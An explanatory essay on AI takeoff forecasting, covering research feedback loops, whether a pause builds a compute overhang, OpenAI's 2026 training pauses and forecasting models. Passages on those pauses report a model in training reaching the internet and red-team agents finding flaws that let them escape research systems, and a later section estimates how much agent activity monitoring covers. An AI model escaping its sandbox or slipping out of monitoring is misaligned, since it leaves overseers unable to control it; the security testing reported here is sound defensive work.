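Faster research leads to better AI, which can then speed up research again, a loop often called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues studied when this loop would sustain its own acceleration, meaning that AI systems would keep speeding up AI progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed.

They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The feedback then depends on three numbers:

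- **Effort per point.** This is how much an additional ECI point raises total research effort, which includes people, agents and experiments.
- **Return to research.** This is how much a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves the efficiency of algorithms. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling every year, so the estimated return is 1%.
- **Points per gain in efficiency.** Past models suggest that 15% more efficient algorithms raise the score by about one point.

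Suppose a new model is one point better than the last and raises research effort by 15%. If each 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, they end up 15% more efficient than they would have been, which adds another point. That point raises research effort by another 15%, and the cycle repeats. If each point adds more than 15% to research effort, progress accelerates.

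Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure at about 9%. They spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At 9%, one extra point leads to another 0.6 points, then 0.34, then 0.2. The additions keep shrinking, so the total levels off at about 2.4 points, including the original one.

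The 9% figure is probably too high. It comes from researchers' own estimates about Claude Mythos Preview, not Claude Opus 4.8. It also treats people's productivity as total research effort. If people account for a third of research spending, making them four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and each new point probably adds more now than it did at the start.

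The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows the threshold for each of four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Effort each ECI point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models only) | 0.8% | 18% |
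| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1% | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1% | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1% | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but 3% would not. Agents may also be making research effort grow faster than it used to, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. The conclusion that the feedback is still too weak therefore depends on numbers that only the developers can check. Cunningham and colleagues asked developers to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and inference.

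Progress could also speed up only temporarily. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. As with Amdahl's law, even reducing that part's compute to zero would only halve the total compute needed. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other part too.

New algorithms may also need more training compute before they are useful. There is evidence that past improvements helped large models more than small ones. If that remains true, automated researchers could discover methods that their developer does not yet have enough chips to use. Adding training compute would then deliver those gains all at once.

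If the feedback does not sustain itself, a one-off increase in experiment compute puts a developer ahead of where it would have been by a fixed amount. In the example above, doubling experiment compute raised research effort by 32%. With a return of 1%, the developer's algorithms would eventually be about 32% more efficient than without the increase. When efficiency triples every year, this is a three-month lead. Feedback at 9% per point would extend the lead to about seven months.

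## Would a pause in AI development build up an overhang?

A pause in AI development would probably build up some overhang, but how much depends on what the pause stops and how it ends. If it stopped only large training runs, chips and algorithms would continue to accumulate. Little would accumulate if it also stopped chip production and research on algorithms. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, for two weeks and then for 11 days, but both pauses were too short to show whether an overhang would build up.

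### The argument and its premises

In this debate, "overhang" usually has Stein-Perlman's preferred meaning, which is how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with an imaginary worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that ends completely after five years. Hardware would keep improving during the ban. Afterwards, developers could train models with far more compute than before, and capabilities would rise very quickly until they returned to their earlier trend. Steady progress might therefore be safer than a ban, because the rapid rise would give safety researchers less time to study each new level of capability and society less time to get used to it.

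This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The pause stops large training runs, but chips and algorithms keep improving.
2. The pause ends suddenly, or developers find a way around it.
3. Developers can quickly turn the accumulated chips and algorithms into more capable models.
4. The rapid progress after the pause does more harm than the extra time does good.

A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2024 post by the LessWrong user RobertM, estimated how large the jump could be after three years. If three generations of chips came out in that time, each four times as good as the last, a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute. The commenter expected better algorithms to add another factor of 64, and budgets that doubled every year to add a factor of 8. Together, these would make the largest training run effectively about 32,000 times as large.

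That estimate is probably much too high. The world's AI compute has been growing about 3.4-fold a year, and algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year. Over three years, the combined gain would be roughly 1,000-fold (39 × 27), and it would be smaller if the pause slowed either trend.

### Would chips keep improving?

RobertM argued that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that advances AI. Chipmakers would have less reason to design better chips or build factories, investors would put less money into research, and fewer people would enter the field. A sharp jump would be plausible if only one of these inputs stopped while the rest continued, but not if they all slowed together. RobertM also noted that chipmakers had been cautious about expanding even during the boom and chip shortage of the time, so they would probably be more cautious if their largest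 customers cut back.

Commenters replied that chipmakers do not depend on a handful of large training runs. Nvidia also sells chips for video games, and people would keep using existing models. Spending on chip research might not fall for several years, because of existing commitments. One commenter doubted that many people would avoid the field unless a pause had already lasted at least five years and seemed likely to continue.

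The way OpenAI divides its compute supports the commenters, at least for a pause that stops only the largest runs. If Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 are typical, final training runs use about 6% of the company's compute (10% of the 56% left after inference), so stopping them would directly remove very little demand for chips. The indirect effect could be larger, because companies also order chips to run the better models they expect to have.

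However, developers could move chips from inference to training after the pause only by serving fewer customers. During the pause, those chips would run more copies of existing models. If the world's compute kept growing 3.4-fold a year, it could run 39 times as many copies of the same model after three years. Some of what supporters of a pause want to postpone, such as large-scale automated research, could therefore happen during the pause if existing models were good enough.

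### Would developers catch up?

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman compared two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers quickly reach the level they would have reached without it, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays all later progress by three years. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where.

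To judge whether a pause would build up an overhang, it would help to know how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If the 2018 model would have been nearly as good, compute matters most and developers could catch up quickly once they had the chips. If it would have been much weaker, they would also need the algorithms and experience that came later.

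A developer might also struggle to make good use of a sudden, very large increase in compute. Stein-Perlman considered a training run of 10^28 operations, roughly 500 times public estimates for GPT-4. He expected such a run to go better if the developer had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A pause would prevent this practice. It would also interrupt the process by which better models bring in revenue, attract staff and speed up research, leading to further progress. He therefore thought a full catch-up was even less realistic than the simple models suggest.

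In both models, developers who pause never get further ahead than they would have been without the pause. If chips and algorithms improve 1,000-fold in three years, developers who never paused would have used the same improvement as it arrived. The danger in the overhang argument is therefore how quickly AI would advance after the pause.

Suppose a dangerous capability is three years of normal progress away, and a three-year pause begins today. Part of the progress that would have happened during the pause builds up as a backlog, which developers work through in the first year afterward. The last column shows how long researchers have with the models that come before the dangerous one, measured from one year's worth of progress to three.

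| Share of normal progress that accumulates | Speed in the first year after the pause | Dangerous capability arrives after | Time with the models just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Normal | 3 years | 2 years |
| None | Normal | 6 years | 2 years |
| Half | 2.5 times normal | 4.5 years | 1.1 years |
| All | 4 times normal | 3.75 years | 6 months |

The pause delays the dangerous capability in every case, but a larger backlog leaves researchers less time with the models that come just before it. A participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, described the same trade-off for a case in which progress only partly catches up after the pause.

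Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which models safety researchers learn most from. In the bottom row, they gain nine months overall but lose a year and a half with the most informative models. That is a bad trade if they can learn little about dangerous models from older ones. If they can make good progress with existing models, they have three extra years to do so before capabilities start rising again.

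RobertM thought that pausing would usually gain time even if researchers did learn most from advanced models. Many people who hold that view already expect the last stage before superhuman AI to take only a couple of years. A pause would shorten that stage substantially only if developers worked through the backlog within months, or a year at most. RobertM considered this unlikely because many of the steps have to be done in sequence. The argument against pausing also assumes that the dangerous capability comes late. If it were only two years of normal progress away, developers who did not pause would reach it before a three-year pause ended.

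The way a pause ends matters as much as its length. Stein-Perlman noted that an overhang does no harm while the restriction holds, so the risk comes from a sudden end or from evasion. The restriction might end suddenly if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country's breakthrough. He suggested that policymakers plan for the end, for example by gradually raising the limit on training compute or replacing it with safety audits.

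Suppose the world's compute has grown 39-fold during a three-year pause and continues to grow 3.4-fold a year. If a regulator then raises the limit on compute sevenfold a year, the ratio of available compute to the limit roughly halves each year. Developers would therefore need about five years to use the whole backlog, whereas without a limit they could use it all at once.

### Has this happened with other technologies?

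AI Impacts looked for historical cases in which a technology followed a clear trend, paused, and then grew rapidly back to the trend, but found no good examples. A case counted only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on the cost and production of various technologies and one with 21 case studies of sudden progress. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

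The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. The next record came in 1947, but speeds did not rise much until 1963. By then, private buyers could get jet engines developed for aircraft. Jet-powered cars pushed the record up rapidly for two years, almost to the earlier trend, before progress stopped again.

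Data on optical cables fit the expected pattern better, but the pause had a technical cause. One generation of cables needed three changes at once, so it arrived late and brought a large improvement. The United States' ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 was another possible example, because industrial methods kept improving during it. AI Impacts could not find usable data on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

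In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, another proposed example of overhang was the US navy between the two world wars. The reply was that other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern, and that a navy's size depends mainly on the international situation.

AI Impacts suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift temporary bans completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments that combine DNA from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced it the following year, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled staff, and the staff may take years to replace. If the banned technology was one of the main uses of its inputs, the ban may slow progress in those inputs too.

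One objection is that AI is different because its bottleneck may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. Most technologies depend more on research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. The land speed record gives this objection some support, since it depended heavily on engines that kept improving during the pause, and it is the only case with a partial catch-up. But record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, while AI is a major part of the market for advanced chips.

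The search is therefore good evidence that an overhang is not automatic, but weak evidence about how likely one would be for AI. Of the outside pauses that ended completely, AI Impacts discusses only two in any detail, the wartime one and Prohibition. Two cases are too few to estimate how often a catch-up follows.

### What each kind of pause would leave behind

The next table compares three-year pauses. The last column gives the largest increase in effective training compute that could come immediately after each pause, if everything the pause doesn't restrict keeps growing at its recent rate.

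| What stops | What accumulates | Largest jump at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | Chips and algorithms | About 1,000-fold |
| All AI research, including work on algorithms | Chips | 39-fold |
| Production of AI chips | Chip designs and unspent money | Small, because new chips take time to make |
| Large runs, research and chip production | Very little | Small |
| Release of new models | Finished models that the public cannot use | None in training, but a large jump for users |

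A halt to the largest runs is probably the easiest of these to agree on, but it leaves the largest overhang. One commenter on RobertM's post thought it would preserve about 90% of the overhang problem. The 1,000-fold figure is still an upper limit, because researchers cannot develop or test some algorithms without large models. Such a halt also lets smaller developers catch up with the leaders, so more companies may be able to race at the frontier when it ends.

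Stopping all AI research would be harder to enforce, since people can try out ideas on small computers. It would also reduce demand for chips more, so the actual increase would probably be well below 39-fold.

Another commenter preferred to delay new chip factories. If a large factory opens five years late, its owner cannot make up the lost production as quickly as a software team can make up lost work. An existing factory that had stopped production could restart much faster than a new one could open. But even a halt to chip production would only slow AI progress, because developers would keep training on existing chips and use each better algorithm as soon as they had it.

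If a pause stops only the release of new models, developers can still train them and learn from doing so. Stein-Perlman pointed out that safety researchers could keep working with advanced models if developers shared them, but society would lose most of its chance to prepare. Developers would also lose revenue from new models and might buy fewer chips.

The essay *We're not ready* describes a global pause that combines several of these measures. It would stop improvements beyond the current state of the art, production of chips for large training runs, and major advances in algorithms. Developers could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would have to stop again once they had gone that far. This design avoids most of the overhang and a sudden end to the pause, but it needs far more international agreement than a limit on training runs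 does.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in February 2026.

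OpenAI's pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in, the warning signs about Astra, and a later incident in which a model in training reached the internet.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days, until 1 October |
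| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Security tests by teams of agents |
| What changed | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No internet access during frontier training |

The August pause was only part of the slowdown. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let individual projects resume as it checked them. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Many other Astra projects were waiting for more secure environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays.

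In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Altman still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026).

Public sources show only part of where the freed compute went. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, but gave no compute figures. The most specific evidence is that researchers moved other work onto about 85% of the chips freed when OpenAI restricted Astra. A partial pause at a company with a queue of experiments therefore mostly redirects compute to other work instead of saving it for later.

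OpenAI used its pause in September to have teams of agents attack its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now bars internet access during frontier training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems three weeks after training resumed.

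Training resumed under stricter rules, as DNA research did in the 1970s. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its new requirements were slowing model releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

The new rules probably also left OpenAI with less usable compute for monitored work after the August pause than before it. At its recent growth rate of fourfold a year, OpenAI's compute grows by about 5% in two weeks, but its expanded monitoring adds 20% overhead.

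Even a complete catch-up would have been hard to detect. Over two weeks, a 5% increase in compute and a 4% gain from better algorithms make training about 10% more effective. That raises a model's ECI score by about two thirds of a point, less than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Outsiders also have trouble telling why a company paused. Yicai quotes people online who suspected that developers could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. If that happened, slow progress after a pause might be due to the failed run rather than the pause.

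A two-week pause at one company also gives chipmakers no reason to change their plans, so OpenAI's pauses cannot test RobertM's central claim that a long industry-wide pause would reduce investment in chips. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries, Forlini reports.

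## What should forecasters do with the idea?

Forecasters can use the overhang idea well if they separate three questions: when a capability first exists, how many instances of it can run, and how much those instances change the world. More compute immediately raises the number of instances that can run. It changes the world only as far as people and other inputs keep up, and it brings new capabilities sooner only after a developer has used it for research and training.

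### One increase in compute, three effects

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 agents that each fix five software bugs a day. People check every fix before release and have time to check 300,000 a day. The agents can't yet design a large program from scratch. The developer's compute then doubles overnight.

By the next morning, 100,000 agents are producing 500,000 fixes a day instead of 250,000. Reviewers can check only 300,000 of them, so users get 20% more fixes. The extra agents don't bring forward the date when an agent first designs a large program. That would require the developer to use some of the new chips for experiments or a larger training run, which takes months.

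Inference scaling is the one partial exception, because it could make the capability available a little earlier, though only in small numbers and at a high price.

The effect on the world also depends on what the instances work on. The 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI would be about a hundredth of the world's workforce at most, too few to cause explosive economic growth. But if all 7 million worked on AI research, they would outnumber the frontier developers' combined staff of about 10,000 by 700 to one.

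### How forecasting models treat compute

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model splits AI research into many tasks. It estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies a similar method to the whole economy. It separates two effects of compute, which correspond to the number of instances and the arrival of capabilities. Compute for inference provides more digital workers for tasks that AI can already do:

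digital workers on a task = compute given to the task ÷ compute one worker needs for it

The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective training compute, from a starting threshold up to full automation. The distance between the threshold and full automation is the "FLOP gap", a concept from Davidson's model. At recent rates, effective compute grows about tenfold a year (a factor of 3.4 from chips times 3 from algorithms), so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take four years to cross and a gap of one would take one year.

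In *GATE*, a model can also do tasks somewhat beyond its training, but each digital worker then needs more compute. Up to a limit, a developer can therefore choose between a larger training run and more compute per worker.

*GATE* treats tasks as complements, so tasks that only people can do limit the economy. Suppose AI can do a fifth of all tasks and provides three times as much work on them as people did. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the economy's effective labour rises by only 15% if the displaced people stop working. The same number of digital workers raises it by 42% if the displaced people all move to the remaining tasks.

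*GATE* assumes a planner who invests as much as is best for society, a weakness that matters for overhangs. Under this assumption, the best investment in AI today is $25 trillion. Epoch AI itself called this result dubious, since investors are unsure of their returns and prefer to scale up in steps. *GATE* also leaves out most of the waiting time for data centres and chip factories.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, covers AI research rather than the whole economy. It divides compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running automated coders. In the model, AI first learns to do all of a company's coding. It then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. After that, it improves without human researchers.

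In this model, running more coders helps less and less, because they end up waiting for experiments. The fastest takeoffs usually happen when research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, the acceleration can stall until the developer gets more compute.

AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In August, the group updated its forecasting model to include the training run that a developer needs before better algorithms can improve its AI models. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely and allows the forecasting model to estimate the effect of policies that reduce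 compute.

The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a developer's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

### The evidence behind the November forecast

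The forecasters' main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

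This is the closest thing so far to an outside check on what developers report about themselves, but readers cannot check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

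Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

### Sudden or gradual?

Takeoff is sudden in these models if AI needs little extra effective compute to go from doing some research tasks to doing all of them, and if better judgement can make up for a shortage of experiments. It is more sudden if developers can apply better algorithms without long training runs, or if there is a classic hardware overhang. The opposite assumptions, or a lasting need for human review, make takeoff gradual.

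The strongest argument for a sudden takeoff is that the acceleration is already under way and may compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. One of Lifland and colleagues' calculations assumes that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. If that multiplier reached 1.7 in November, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in six months. Two more such increases would make progress almost ten times as fast by November 2027. METR also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

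But this trend has only two points, and both are uncertain. If the total acceleration is 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of it, then AI speeds up progress only about 1.2-fold, which would mean no growth since May.

The best case for a gradual takeoff comes from how AI performs in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts imply. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier. Physical limits also suggest a gradual takeoff. Epoch AI expected longer construction times to delay the first trillion-dollar collection of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

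METR's and Naam's findings can both be true, since METR measured progress on well-defined tasks and says its index may overstate real improvement. The disagreement is about whether faster progress on these tasks will soon carry over to messy ones. The evidence for acceleration is stronger than it was in the summer, but it remains unproven that the gains will carry over.

Even a gradual takeoff could greatly increase research output. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, without assuming full automation of coding. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035.

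### If a developer's compute tripled in a quarter

Suppose a developer's usable compute goes from 1 million to 3 million H100e in three months. The table divides this compute using the shares Dean forecast for the leading AI company in early 2027.

| Use | Share | Before, H100e | After, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 30% | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Generating training data | 27% | 270,000 | 810,000 |
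| Serving customers | 20% | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Experiments | 14% | 140,000 | 420,000 |
| Research agents | 6% | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Monitoring | 3% | 30,000 | 90,000 |

The earlier estimate for Blackwell racks works out to about five agents with long histories per H100e, for a model the size of Kimi K2.6. A leading developer's best model is probably larger, so this calculation uses one agent per H100e. The developer then goes from 60,000 to 180,000 research agents, and from 200,000 to 600,000 agents working for customers.

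More compute does not automatically increase the share of agent activity that a developer monitors. At OpenAI's monitoring overhead of 20%, watching all the agents would at first take 52,000 H100e (20% of the agents' 260,000). The developer has 30,000 for monitoring, enough to cover 58% of the agents' activity. If compute for agents and for monitoring both triple, coverage stays at 58%. Full coverage would then take 156,000 H100e, so the developer would have to choose to move another 66,000 to monitoring, only about 3% of its new chips.

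The next step is to apply diminishing returns. For customers, the earlier formula for AI and human effort gives the increase in finished work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 in the low case and 0.5 in the middle case. In the high case, the agents need no help from people.

For research, a simple rule is enough:

research effort = √(effect of experiments × effect of labour)

This corresponds to an elasticity of 1, close to the AI Futures Model's default of about 0.87. By default, that model also counts a tripling of experiment compute as only about a doubling. In the low case, the extra agents add no useful labour because people still make all the important decisions. In the middle case, tripling the agents multiplies labour by only 1.7, because the model allows for the difficulty of working in parallel. In the high case, labour triples.

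| Result, compared with no increase in compute | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| Finished work for customers | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Research effort | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Eventual lead in algorithms | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |

The last row uses the same return to research and yearly growth in efficiency as the earlier estimate of a three-month lead, and leaves out any further feedback from better AI.

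The whole range of estimates comes from one assumption about how much of the work still depends on people. Forecasters who want to narrow it should therefore study human review and decision-making before trying to improve the count of agents.

The larger training budget has a separate effect, which is the same in all three cases. If 15% more effective compute adds one ECI point, tripling effective compute adds about eight. That is roughly half a year of progress at the current rate of 15 points a year, but the gain comes only after the developer trains a new model.

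These gains also assume that the tripling comes on top of normal growth. At OpenAI's recent rate of fourfold a year, compute triples in nine or ten months anyway. If the new chips had only arrived earlier than planned, the developer's compute advantage would be gone by then, although it would keep what it had learned.

### Signs to watch

No single figure shows how large an overhang is. The table lists six signs that outsiders can at least partly track, along with an innocent explanation for each.

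| Sign | What it may indicate | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rents rise | Demand is growing faster than supply | New trade rules or a change in contract terms |
| Developers tighten usage limits | They are short of inference compute | They moved chips to training |
| Price per completed task falls | The same budget pays for more work | Lower profit margins, which add no capacity |
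| Inference takes a larger share of compute | More instances are running | A pause in training |
| Agents per researcher increase | Research is becoming more automated | Agents spend longer on tasks that fail |
| Chips take longer to go from delivery to use | Power or buildings are short | Companies are stocking up for a planned opening |

The signs are more useful together. If rents rise while chips wait longer for power, a new power line could release a lot of compute at once. If rents fall and developers relax their limits, a classic hardware overhang may be building.

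Forecasters need to take particular care with changes in the inference share, because these can affect both how many instances a developer can run and when its next capability arrives. If a developer raises the share from 44% to 60% with the same total compute, it can run 36% more instances. But it has 29% less compute for training and experiments, so its next capability will probably come later.

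### Two questions with clear answers

A good forecast question names its data source, dates and threshold in advance, and states what happens if the data disappear. Here is one for chip rents:

*Will the average hourly rent of an Nvidia B200 be at least 10% higher in June 2027 than in December 2026?* The answer depends on the average of all Ornn's prices for each month. If Ornn stops publishing the price or changes its method, the question is void.

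Monthly averages reduce the effect of one unusual day. A "yes" would be strong evidence of a continuing shortage, since chips normally lose value as they age. A "no" would be weaker evidence that the shortage had ended, because newer chips could push down the B200's rental price even while compute overall remained scarce.

For the price per completed task, forecasters need a fixed set of tasks:

*Will the cost per completed software task fall by at least two-thirds between 1 January and 1 July 2027?* Before January, the organiser chooses 200 unpublished tasks with automatic tests. On each date, it runs every model on an agreed list of sellers and finds the cheapest one that completes at least 60% of the tasks. The cost is the total bill at list prices, including failed attempts, divided by the number of completed tasks. If no model reaches 60% in January, the question is void.

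The threshold lies between two existing estimates, so the result would favour one over the other. Roodman and Bye's estimate of a 13-fold annual fall implies a 3.6-fold fall in six months, while Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 4.7-fold annual fall on software tasks implies a 2.2-fold fall.

### Common mistakes

Forecasters can easily mistake the number of digital workers for the number of jobs replaced. The two can differ even where AI is much cheaper than people. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of an engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer, but the engineer may spend most of the day on other work.

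Forecasters can also mistakenly count efficiency gains twice. The roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute already includes a threefold gain from algorithms. A forecaster who also cuts the compute per instance to a third to account for those algorithms will wrongly project a 30-fold increase in instances.

Forecasters can similarly confuse productive staff with fast progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these answers very weak evidence and estimated that the company's overall pace was only about twice as fast. Conversely, if research effort rises with the square root of labour, a 1.7-fold acceleration requires almost three times as much labour.

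Some forecasts are conditional, and people can easily drop the condition when repeating them. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. A forecaster might accept a 60% chance of some capability in 2027 under that assumption, but see a 50% chance of a slowdown that would delay it to 2028 or later. Their overall probability for 2027 should then be 30%.

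Agreement between methods can also create false confidence. In August, AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when coding would be automated, got similar answers and found this somewhat encouraging. Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised all of its authors. The same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.
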